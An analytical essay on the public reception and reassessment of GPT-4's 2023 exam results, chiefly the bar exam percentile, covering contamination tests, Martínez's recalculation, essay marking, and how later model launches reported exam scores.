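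Many reports were also unclear about which product had earned the scores. Stephen's Lighthouse's *ChatGPT and Various Exam Results* (2023), a blog post from March 15, reproduced OpenAI's table with its percentiles under a title that named ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. The ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, reported that "the latest version" of ChatGPT had passed the bar exam. But GPT-4 was available only to subscribers paying $20 a month and to some developers. A reader who tried a legal question on the free version of ChatGPT would have gotten an answer from GPT-3.5, which had failed the exam.

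People remembered the bar exam above all. None of these headlines mentioned the Biology Olympiad, one of GPT-4's strongest results. Karen Sloan of Reuters asked Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, why the bar result was getting more attention than the others. Silverman pointed to the exam's reputation for difficulty and thought people would be less impressed by a test for high-school students, like the SAT, than by "the test to become a lawyer".

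The size of the jump must also have drawn attention to the bar exam score. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, by Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, noted that the gain over GPT-3.5 was 80 percentile points, far larger than on any other exam, compared with 36 points on the GRE Verbal. Journalists could therefore report the largest gain on the most respected test. Casetext, which had helped to run the exam, was soon advertising the coverage. Its *Study on Impressive UBE Score by GPT-4* lists the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*.

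At least one journalist tried a small test of the claims. Gulf News' *This is what happened when GPT-4 was put to the test* describes giving ten LSAT-style logic questions to GPT-3.5, which got six right, and GPT-4, which got nine. Ten questions are too few to settle much, but the article also examined how the answers differed, which percentiles don't show. GPT-4 kept to the facts relevant to the conclusion, while GPT-3.5 was distracted by irrelevant ones. The writer also cautioned that the LSAT presents information in a clearly organized way.

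### What lawyers made of the bar result

Lawyers had the most reason to care about the bar exam, and they drew several different conclusions from the same number.

Sloan's report for Reuters, published the day after the launch, opened with the careful claim that AI could now outperform most law school graduates "on the bar exam". It identified two of the four researchers as Casetext employees and included a reply from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which said that lawyers have skills, gained through education and experience, that "AI cannot currently match". The reply was slightly awkward for the examiners, because if those skills separate lawyers from GPT-4 but do not show up in the score, the exam also fails to measure them in human candidates.

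Above the Law, a legal news site, argued with some glee that the result was better evidence of the bar exam's flaws than of the software's ability. It wrote that the examiners had spent years defending "a test that a computer can now easily game" when they could have been reforming how lawyers qualify.

Others took the score as evidence about legal work. Illinois Institute of Technology, where Daniel Katz teaches, claimed in a press release that a study by Katz and colleagues proved an AI program could perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". Casetext, in a statement quoted in LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), called the model's ability to interpret text the start of "a new age in the practice of law" and said the implications went "far beyond passing the bar exam". The institute stood to gain reputation from the result, and Casetext stood to gain sales.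 Their claims had some basis, because the exam's two performance tests imitate legal work, although no real client's case depends on the answers.

A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, drew a narrower lesson about how fast models were improving, noting that GPT-4 had passed at the earliest end of the range Katz and Bommarito had predicted. This inference is better supported than the claims about legal work because it requires only that one model failed and the next passed under roughly comparable conditions, not that the exam measures what lawyers do.

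By the autumn there was more doubt, some of it from people close to the original study. Megan Ma and Jay Mandal worked at CodeX, the Stanford center with ties to three of the study's four researchers. In *Overcoming Turing*, published in November 2023, they asked what a model's success on these exams represented, a question they called "The Big So What". They answered that nobody had ever used such exams alone to judge people. Many lawyers would agree, they wrote, that the bar exam falls far short of measuring the ability to do good legal work. They also thought that exams had simply become a new kind of benchmark, though exams had appealed partly because they came from outside the field.

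OpenAI's "top 10%" figure for the bar exam was still circulating in 2024. The Association of American Law Schools' *A Look at ChatGPT’s Performance on the Bar Exam* relayed a Fast Company article that quoted OpenAI's sentence. In April, the New York State Bar Association reported on its course for practicing lawyers, where Martínez spoke. *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) called the 90th-percentile score one of the most celebrated moments of the AI revolution, then explained why Martínez thought it was too high. By then the story also included a detail that was not in OpenAI's table, that the chatbot had finished in six minutes.

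At the course, Martínez discussed what a percentile means on an exam that people only need to pass. He compared it to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone taking that test may not train to run faster, so their time is a poor measure of how fast they could go. Law schools use LSAT scores to choose between applicants, so candidates have a reason to score as high as they can, but points above the pass mark on the bar exam are worth very little to them. Readers who took "top 10%" to mean better than nine in ten lawyers were therefore comparing GPT-4 with people who had mostly been trying only to pass, some of whom had failed.

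### What reached lawmakers

On May 16, 2023, two months after the launch, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), no senator or witness mentioned an exam score in almost three hours of discussion. The bar exam would have been a natural topic, since many of the people in the room were lawyers.

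The senators had formed their impressions by using the technology or having their staff use it. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened with a recording of a speech that ChatGPT had written and another program had read in a copy of his voice. Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Mazie Hirono joked that a speech generated in her style was good enough to make her wonder what she needed her staff for.

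These trials were unscientific, but they were more relevant to the senators' worries than an exam would have been. A false polling address shows directly how a chatbot could mislead voters. A 90th-percentile score on the bar exam has no obvious bearing on that risk and might even have been reassuring.

Jobs came up repeatedly, and Blumenthal called job losses his biggest nightmare. Altman answered that GPT-4 was good at "doing tasks, not jobs", though he expected it to automate some jobs entirely. He did not cite the exam table for either point. When senators asked how the law should identify dangerous models, Altman proposed thresholds based on computing power, or on abilities such as persuading people or helping to create new biological agents. He also suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. None of the 34 exams in OpenAI's table tests for these abilities.

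The committee came closest to discussing the tables of exam scores when Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, like nutrition labels on food. Altman thought it was a great idea and said that companies should also publish their own test results, including weaknesses. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, also wanted labels, but said that the more a model's training data contains of whatever a test covers, "the less you can get a proper read on that". He was describing contamination, but he did not connect it with the exam scores.

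Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), has no exam scores either. He made the case for GPT-4 with examples of its use. Khan Academy was building a tutor with it, Morgan Stanley was using it to search its own research, and lawyers were using it for research and drafting through a product called Harvey. He also described Ben Whittle, a pool installer with dyslexia who believed that an AI tool for writing emails had helped him win a $260,000 contract. His figures were mostly about safety and accuracy, including a claim that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

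Altman did not explain the change of emphasis, but it was plausibly because of his audience. A high score on a professional exam makes a product look capable in a launch document, but it would have invited senators worried about unemployment to ask which profession AI would threaten next.

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, published that autumn, includes "score highly on school exams" in a list of things that AI models could do, alongside making apps, writing convincing news articles, and translating and summarizing long documents. The passage then turns to the potential for making workers more productive, and after that to risks that cross national borders. It uses exam success as one of several signs of general ability, and does not infer from it that any particular job is at risk or that the models are dangerous.

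The wording is also more modest than most press coverage, since it refers to school exams and not to the bar. The UK government published the paper on October 25, 2023, to inform discussion at its AI Safety Summit, and stated that the paper did not represent government policy. Outside experts, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed it. The exam scores would have added little for a reader like him, but they gave ministers and officials a quick idea of what the models could do.

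### A scale that readers already knew

An ordinary user could easily have missed how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Guzman quoted, that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and showed only when a task was complex enough. The usual benchmarks showed the improvement in terms that only specialists understood, but anyone could understand a move from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably.

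Exam tables were useful mainly because teachers, employers and officials had to decide in 2023 how seriously to take the technology, and most of them could not judge a technical benchmark. The tables let them see, on a scale they already used for people, that a great deal had changed between one model and the next. Martínez, whose large correction to GPT-4's percentile put it nearer the 62nd among first-time candidates, still called the improvement impressive.

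Exams also let people make specific predictions that could be proved wrong. Katz told Sloan that he had heard many people say a model might manage the multiple-choice questions "but it will never get the essays". Even if one disputes how he and his colleagues marked those essays, GPT-4's answers were largely relevant and coherent, and anyone could read them.

We can infer much more from a person's exam score than how well they did on the exam. A person who passes the bar exam has usually spent three years in law school, and we can assume that they understand everyday situations, remember what a client told them yesterday, and could solve a simple puzzle. Examiners don't test for these abilities because they can take them for granted in people, but nobody could assume that GPT-4 had them. Ma and Mandal cite tests of abstract reasoning that people find easy and on which GPT-4 succeeded only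 about 30 to 33 percent of the time.

The exams' familiarity helped people understand the scores, but it also led some to read too much into them. BestColleges treated the score as if it were a license, and Illinois Institute of Technology treated it as evidence of ability at legal tasks in general. The law firm Fisher Phillips had made a similar leap about CoCounsel. All three were writing for publication, two of them for institutions with many lawyers, and casual readers were probably no more careful.

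It is less clear whether the misreading did any harm. Martínez feared that the publicity would lead judges to misapply the law, lawyers to serve clients badly, and people without lawyers to rely on GPT-4 in court. He also thought law students might lose interest in learning skills that a machine seemed to have mastered. These effects are plausible, but he gave no data on what people did after hearing about the score. Lawyers who relied too heavily on chatbots may have done so because the answers were fluent and quick, whether or not they had heard of the exam result.

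Altman was more optimistic about the public. He told the senators that users were "pretty sophisticated", knew roughly where the mistakes were likely to be, and checked the models' answers. He gave no evidence for this either. He also said he worried that people would use their own judgment less as the models improved.

An online game from the same year gives some reason to doubt that people understood what chatbots could do. According to Ma and Mandal, researchers at the company AI21 Labs had more than two million people chat for two minutes with either a stranger or a chatbot and then guess which it was. Only 68 percent guessed correctly, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Many players assumed that a chatbot would be more polite than a person or unable to use slang, and they were often wrong. The game did not involve exams, so it is not evidence of how people interpreted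 a bar score. But people who misjudged a chatbot while talking to it would probably have found it at least as hard to judge one from a percentile.

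## Were the scores right? Leaked questions, percentiles and essay marks

Programmers were among the first to find reason to doubt the scores. Codeforces, a programming contest site, dates its problems, so anyone could compare GPT-4's results on problems from before and after September 2021, when most of its training data ended. Horace He, a machine learning engineer, tested GPT-4 on problems from the site's easy category. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

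Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck is not a plausible explanation for such a clean split. If the date made no difference and GPT-4 could solve ten of the twenty, the chance that those would be exactly the ten older ones is 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty is also an unlikely explanation. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12, and problems don't become that much harder in a week.

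They also gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, and it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorized the page from its training data.

None of this affects the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's exam table. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that OpenAI had used recent contests and that GPT-4 did very badly on them, but they were concerned about the other exams. If GPT-4 could look like a competent programmer by remembering solutions, it might look like a competent biologist or lawyer the same way. They knew of no clean way to sort the other exams' questions by date, so they could not repeat the experiment, but they thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination.

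### What a search for copied text can miss

OpenAI's main evidence against contamination was a search of the training data for three 50-character strings from each question. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it finds only exact copies. For example, a practice question on the web might begin "Maria invests $4,000 at 5 percent interest for three years", while the exam has David investing $6,000 at 7 percent for four years. Anyone who remembers the solution to the first can solve the second, but the two sentences share no 50-character string.

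Such misses also weaken OpenAI's comparison of seen and unseen questions. If the "unseen" group contains many reworded copies, GPT-4 had help with both groups, and similar scores on the two prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended a method that turns each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They admitted that someone would still have to decide how similar is too similar, and that there is no objective way to do so.

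The search can also flag questions that had not leaked. For the written sections of the AP exams, OpenAI used the 2022 questions, which came out after the cutoff for most of the training data. The search still flagged four of the five written questions in AP US History and three of the five in AP World History. The training data did include a small amount of later text, but the search more likely matched old documents quoted in the questions.

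Those 2022 questions are the closest thing in OpenAI's results to He's experiment. GPT-4 earned 95 percent of the written points in US History, compared with 96 percent on the multiple-choice section. In Biology it earned 85 percent, compared with 97, and in Calculus BC 50 percent, compared with 56. The largest drop was in Microeconomics, from 90 percent on multiple choice to 45 percent on the written section. The comparison is loose because written and multiple-choice sections are not equally hard. But a model that depended on remembered answers would probably have done much worse on most of the new questions, as GPT-4 did on Codeforces.

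Results from a German exam also suggest that GPT-4 could answer new questions. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three sittings of the written medical licensing exam. GPT-4 averaged 85 percent, against 76 percent for students. It did best on the April 2022 sitting, held seven months after its main training data ended, answering 287 of 315 questions correctly (91 percent).

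On several exams in OpenAI's table, GPT-4 did no better on questions flagged as seen in training than on the others. The largest of these exams, a self-assessment program for physicians, has 1,080 questions. GPT-4 got 73.0 percent of the flagged questions right and 75.1 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) points to similar results on the reading sections of the SAT, GRE and LSAT, and concludes that the high scores reflect reading comprehension, not memory. That conclusion is probably right, but it relies on the same search for seen questions that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized.

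They also looked for other signs of memorization, such as sensitivity to wording. Melanie Mitchell had changed some details of an MBA exam question in a way that would not fool a person, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader replied under their post that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's version correctly every time in a brief trial. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that evidence about the older model does not necessarily apply to the newer one.

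OpenAI's search had found no overlap for the bar exam, and Narayanan and Kapoor treated the exam as a likely exception because they inferred that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX had created a new one. Their inference was only partly right, because the written questions were recent but the multiple-choice questions were not. Katz and colleagues explain that the latter were official questions from earlier sittings, which the examiners had begun selling as a practice exam in 2021. Reworded versions could have reached the web in study notes, and OpenAI's search would have missed them.

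There is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized programming problems, but OpenAI had kept old problems out of its Codeforces test. Nobody has shown that leaks raised the other exam scores by much, and results on newer questions suggest that they did not.

### How one score became four percentiles

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam has held up much less well. OpenAI cited official score distributions for most of its percentiles, but Eric Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found none cited for the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the original researchers had used a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Illinois did not yet use the Uniform Bar Exam, but its exam was similar enough that candidates elsewhere used its charts to estimate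 their rank.

On that chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 is close to it. But this percentile is relative to February candidates, many of whom had failed the exam in July. Most law students graduate in spring and take it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time ones. The median score on the February chart is about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

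On the latest July chart, from 2018, GPT-4's score falls to the 68th percentile. Reuters reported this figure from the preprint in May 2023, and it also appears in the body of the 2024 published version. The published abstract reads "below the 69th percentile", which is why many later reports give 69.

The July group also includes people who have failed before. Nationally they make up about 23 percent of it, and on the multiple-choice half they score 16 points lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only. No score distribution for them was available, so he estimated one, assuming their scores follow a bell curve.

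The examiners do publish first-time candidates' average on the multiple-choice half, which is 143.8 points. They scale the written half to have about the same average, so Martínez doubled the figure to get 287.6 for the whole exam. To find the spread of scores, he used the pass mark and pass rate in New York, which has the most candidates. The share of candidates who fail shows how far the pass mark lies below the average, counted in standard deviations. The standard deviation is then

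σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them (negative when the pass mark is below the average). The percentiles he published imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, and on a bell curve that is the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he compared GPT-4 with only the people who had passed, since a reader who hears "top 10 percent on the bar exam" may be thinking of lawyers. He removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score lower than GPT-4, but about 31 of those fail. GPT-4 therefore scores higher than about 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45 percent.

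Martínez gives this figure as the 45th percentile in his results section and tables, but as the 48th in his abstract and discussion. The arithmetic supports the 45th. The 48th, which most news reports repeated, may be left over from an earlier version of the paper in which he estimated the spread differently.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written answers (140) |
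|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Candidates who passed | ~45th (48th in the abstract) | ~69th | ~15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. OpenAI wrote of "test-takers", and the fairest reading of that is probably the July group, because most people take the exam in July. Using the February group without saying so is much harder to justify. OpenAI had also described the percentiles in its chart as conservative, but the bar exam figure was not.

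Martínez's estimates are approximate, because he combined a national average with one state's pass rate and real scores may not follow a bell curve exactly. His figures for first-time candidates and for those who passed could easily be wrong by a few points, but not by enough to support the 90th percentile claim.

The original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and even considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. But neither point addresses the objection that February candidates are unusually weak. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, so any later decline among students would raise GPT-4's rank on both charts.

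Katz and Bommarito agreed with Martínez that percentiles are difficult to calculate because score distributions aren't published. Their draft had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, and they promised to clear up "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version. That version, published in April 2024, cites Martínez's study. Its abstract describes the score of about 297 as well above every state's pass mark and doesn't mention a percentile.

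OpenAI never really defended the claim it had made famous. It declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*. When Live Science asked about the study for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where the relevant line says that Casetext and CodeX ran the exam. That line doesn't explain why OpenAI put an unsourced percentile in the report's abstract.

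Live Science and Tech Brew also made errors when they reported the correction. Live Science gave the 48th percentile as GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates, when it was the rank among people who had passed. Tech Brew described 297 as the multiple-choice score, but it was the score for the whole exam.

### Repeating the multiple-choice section

Martínez also checked the score of 298 on which the disputed percentiles were based, starting with the multiple-choice half. He followed the method of Katz and colleagues but added more runs, testing GPT-4 five times with each combination of two prompts and five temperature settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent over these 50 runs, compared with 75.7 percent originally.

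Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference. The averages for the ten combinations ranged only from 75.0 to 76.6 percent. This is good evidence that the original researchers reported the multiple-choice result accurately and that it did not depend on a lucky run. It cannot rule out contamination, because a model that had seen the questions would do well every time.

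Both original prompts were fairly helpful, though. They told GPT-4 to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and specified the answer format. When Martínez tried a prompt that said little more than "Please answer the following question", the average fell to 70.9 percent. It rose to 79.5 percent with his best settings and several worked examples.

The difference moves GPT-4's scaled score on the multiple-choice half from about 150 to 164, and its rank among people who had passed from the 48th percentile to the 82nd. If its written score stayed at 140, its total would be between 290 and 304, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. That total would put it between the 53rd and about the 68th percentile of first-time candidates.

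The original test gave GPT-4 no worked examples, so it probably understated what the model could do. The bar exam and LSAT scores in OpenAI's table also came from different prompting methods, so any gap between them may partly reflect the prompting.

### Marking the written answers

The written half of the bar exam is harder to check. Official graders receive training and detailed guidelines for each essay question, including a sheet of the points the question's writers expected. Before they begin, they mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree on what deserves a 4 or a 5. The two lawyers who marked GPT-4's answers did not report using the official guidelines or being trained as bar exam graders.

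The sample answers they used as a guide came from Maryland, which describes them as neither average nor necessarily perfect. Martínez pointed out that nobody knows what marks these answers received. A grader can use them to judge whether an answer is roughly as good as a successful candidate's, but they are a poor guide to whether it deserves 3.9 or 4.2. As far as the paper reports, the colleagues who checked some of the marks had no official guidelines either.

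The conversion from marks to points is another problem. GPT-4's average of 4.2 out of 6 and its 140 of the 200 written points both come to 70 percent, and ChatGPT's points fit the same proportion. Real examiners adjust the written scores to match the distribution of the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 could be worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how well the other candidates wrote.

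The shortcut is fairly reasonable, since a passing mark of 4 converts to about 133 points, half of New York's pass mark of 266. But Martínez's percentiles for the written half are based on the same 140 points, so they are no more certain than the original marks.

Martínez's most striking figure, the 15th percentile among people who passed, needs particular caution. To calculate it, he removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with a good multiple-choice score. He acknowledged that the assumption was implausible, but argued that the errors for the two halves would balance out on average. Even if they do, the figure for the written half alone may be far from accurate.

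Small differences in marking have large effects on these ranks. Martínez calculated that scoring nine points lower on the written half would have dropped GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, and two experienced graders could easily differ by that much.

GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, even if its essay marks were somewhat off. Martínez agreed that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to undermine the pass.

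He still had some reason to suspect that the marks were generous. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 on the three most writing-heavy exams in OpenAI's table, but it did much better on the bar exam essays. He also cited a study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4's grades on law school exams ranged from B to C-minus. But bar essays reward finding the right rule and applying it, while AP English essays depend more on style and interpretation, so GPT-4 could have been better at bar essays.

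### What one run of one set of exams can show

OpenAI's table has no error bars. Martínez's 50 runs suggest that chance variation between runs matters little on a long multiple-choice exam, at least for the average. The choice of questions matters more. If the 40 questions on GRE Quantitative were a random sample of possible ones, the usual 95 percent margin of error on GPT-4's 33 right answers would be about five questions either way, giving a scaled score from 158 to 168. In OpenAI's figures, 157 is at the 62nd percentile and 165 at the 85th.

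A student's GRE score is uncertain for the same reason, and universities use it anyway. But a model can take far more practice exams in an afternoon than a student can. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4 on many more of them and reported the average score, at least for exams with enough practice material on sale.

Scores on the written exams are even less certain, because each essay mark depends on a single attempt and one or two markers. GPT-4's poor result in AP English Literature rests partly on three essays, for which it earned 39 percent of the points. Another attempt or marker might have produced a different mark. People who cited the result as proof that GPT-4 could not write relied on evidence at least as weak as the bar exam essay marks.

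The table also doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done on exams that OpenAI did not choose. Most of the exams it chose were American. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what large language models still lack, reports that GPT-4 solved only about 20 percent of the mathematics problems on India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the country's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 also struggled with the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam.

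A launch document with these exams near the top would have given a different impression of the same model. However, 20% is not a percentile, and many people may also miss most of the questions on an exam designed to separate very strong applicants. OpenAI published bad results in mathematics, so it cannot have picked only exams that suited GPT-4. But it gave no rule for choosing the exams, so the number of high scores in the table is not evidence of how GPT-4 would do on exams in general.

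### A new exam with official examiners

The best way to address most of these doubts is to give models an unseen exam and have its usual examiners mark the answers. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, made this possible in 2025. It was recruiting for 13 positions, and the government office that supports it wanted to know whether AI could help with its work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam under the same rules as the human candidates.

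The knowledge test had 50 questions with three options each. In the practical part, candidates had two hours to write a judgment in a fictional case. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. They used 250 questions and five cases from past exams to develop a system that searched Polish legal sources for relevant material. They settled on their methods before the real exam, much as OpenAI had done with its paired practice exams.

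The models scored satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. Their answers contained incorrect citations of legal provisions, invented material and weak arguments. The results on past exams had looked good, so without the official examiners the researchers might well have concluded that the models were ready to pass.

Karp and colleagues also had language models mark the answers, a cheap method that has become common in AI research. The models' marks often differed from those of the official committee. Earlier research had found that such markers tend to favor long answers and can change their scores when the prompt is reworded. They could mark hundreds of essays affordably, but this would not solve the problem Martínez identified, because the marks would still not be the ones official graders would give.

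A Brazilian study that the paper reviews found a similar split. Models did well enough on the multiple-choice stage of the national bar exam to advance, but legal specialists judged their written work on the second stage incomplete, incoherent or procedurally flawed. In both countries, the multiple-choice scores alone would have made the models look much closer to qualifying than they were.

The Polish result does not show that GPT-4's bar exam essays deserved to fail. The Polish exam was in a different language, covered a different legal system, and was open only to qualified lawyers and judges with at least five years' experience. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

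## How exam tables spread and then left model announcements, 2023 to 2024

While outsiders were still checking GPT-4's scores, other developers began to publish exam results. The first was Google, which reported in May 2023 that its new language model, PaLM 2, could pass advanced language proficiency exams. In June, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese company SenseTime reported results for their model InternLM on GAOKAO-Bench, a benchmark of past questions from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. These developers chose exams that suited their message or their audience. Google was promoting PaLM 2's command of many languages, and the gaokao means more to Chinese readers than the American bar exam does.

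Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, followed OpenAI's example most closely. The first paragraph of its July launch post, *Claude 2* (2023), gives the model's score on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam as 76.5 percent, up from 73.0 percent for Claude 1.3. The paragraph also places Claude 2 above the 90th percentile of college students applying to graduate school on the GRE's reading and writing tests, and about level with the median applicant in quantitative reasoning.

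Claude 2's bar score was slightly above the 75.7 percent that Katz and colleagues had measured for GPT-4, but the difference was less than two correct answers out of 200 questions. Anthropic left out the essays, so readers could not tell from the announcement whether Claude 2 would have passed. However, Anthropic did identify the comparison group for its GRE percentiles, which OpenAI had not done for the bar exam, and it reported a mediocre result alongside two good ones.

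xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried something different with Grok-1 in November 2023. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Unveils Grok, an AI Assistant with a "Rebellious Streak"*, the company tested its model on that year's Hungarian national high-school mathematics exam, which came out after xAI had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59 percent, a C, and Claude 2 got 55 percent, also a C. GPT-4 got a B with 68 percent, as the Prompt Engineering Guide records. This was a better answer to the worry about leaked questions than OpenAI's search for copied text, and xAI published the result even though a rival had won. But it was one exam in one subject, and a gap of four points between Grok-1 and Claude 2 is weak evidence that either was better.

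In December 2023, Google introduced Gemini 1.0 and claimed that its largest version, Ultra, was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a 2020 collection of exam-style questions. The expert score, 89.8 percent, was an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues had made without testing any experts. Ultra's score of 90.0 percent came from a method that drew on many attempts at each question. With the usual five worked examples, Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below both the expert estimate and GPT-4's score.

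The table below shows where developers put human exams in their launch documents.

| Date | Model | Human exams reported | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Bar exam, LSAT, SAT, GRE, AP and others | Headline text and a full table |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 (Google) | Language proficiency exams | Text of the announcement |
| June 2023 | InternLM (Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime) | Gaokao questions, as a benchmark | Headline text |
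| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Bar multiple choice, GRE | Opening paragraph |
| November 2023 | Grok-1 (xAI) | Hungarian mathematics exam | After the standard benchmarks |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 (Google) | MMLU against an expert estimate | Headline text |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | LSAT, bar multiple choice, GRE, school mathematics contests | Separate table in the model card |
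| March 2024 | Grok-1.5 (xAI) | None | Absent |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No named exam; a benchmark of school exam questions from several countries | Chart |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None | Absent |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | LSAT, SAT, GMAT, GRE and 15 AP exams | Table deep in the report |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | LSAT and others | Chart, below the headline results |

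Exams appeared lower in model announcements before they disappeared from them. In 2023 most of these developers mentioned an exam, or a benchmark made from exam questions, near the top. In 2024 none of them opened with an admission or licensing exam, though three still reported some further down. xAI had dropped its Hungarian exam by the next version of Grok, Grok-1.5. The results The Decoder listed for that model came from MMLU, two mathematics benchmarks and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

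### Claude 3 and the exams it did not win

In March 2024 Anthropic released three Claude 3 models: Opus, the most capable, then Sonnet and Haiku. The abstract of the model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), mentions MMLU and two newer benchmarks but no exam. The exam results are in a separate table on the seventh page, after a larger one for standard benchmarks.

Opus compared better with GPT-4 in the benchmark table than in the exam table. It led on eleven of the twelve standard benchmarks that had scores for both models. Some of the leads were tiny, but on HumanEval it scored 84.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 67.0. On the twelfth benchmark, a set of biomedical questions, Opus was ahead with worked examples in the prompt and 0.3 points behind without them. In the exam table, it trailed GPT-4 on the LSAT and on both multiple-choice sections of the GRE.

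For these exams Anthropic quoted OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 with image input. The comparison looks quite different with the text-only scores alongside.

| Exam | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 with image input | GPT-4 without image input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 161 | 163 | 161 |
| GRE Quantitative | 159 | 163 | 157 |
| GRE Verbal | 166 | 169 | 165 |
| GRE Writing | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Opus tied the text-only GPT-4, the version available in March 2023, on the LSAT and beat it on all three parts of the GRE. Anthropic instead compared Opus with the GPT-4 that could read images, and this choice of version determined which company appeared to be ahead. The comparison was fair to OpenAI, since Opus could read images too. Anthropic was also fair on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, where it quoted the text-only GPT-4's score, which was the higher of the two.

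The two companies had also used different questions. Anthropic averaged Opus's scores on three official LSAT practice tests from 2019 and 2020, using worked examples from two others. GPT-4's 163 came from a single test and would have been 169 without the questions flagged as seen in training. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, reports each candidate's score with a band of about three points on either side to allow for measurement error. Averaging three tests narrows that band for Opus but not for GPT-4, so a two-point gap is very weak evidence of which model was better.

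The bar exam row is the most informative. Anthropic used the examiners' official practice exam from 2021, which appears to be the one that Katz and colleagues had bought to test GPT-4. If so, this is the only row in the exam table where both models faced the same questions. Opus answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 75.7 percent for GPT-4, a difference of about 19 questions out of 200.

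But in the same row, Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model, scored 71 percent on the bar exam questions. That was below the 76.5 percent Anthropic had announced for Claude 2 eight months earlier, and also below Claude 1.3's score. Anthropic did not discuss the drop, and elsewhere in the model card it describes Sonnet as "improving on Claude 2 on all axes". Either that was untrue of bar exam questions or the company had changed its procedure between the two launches. The Claude 3 models got no worked examples for this exam, which may account for some of the drop.

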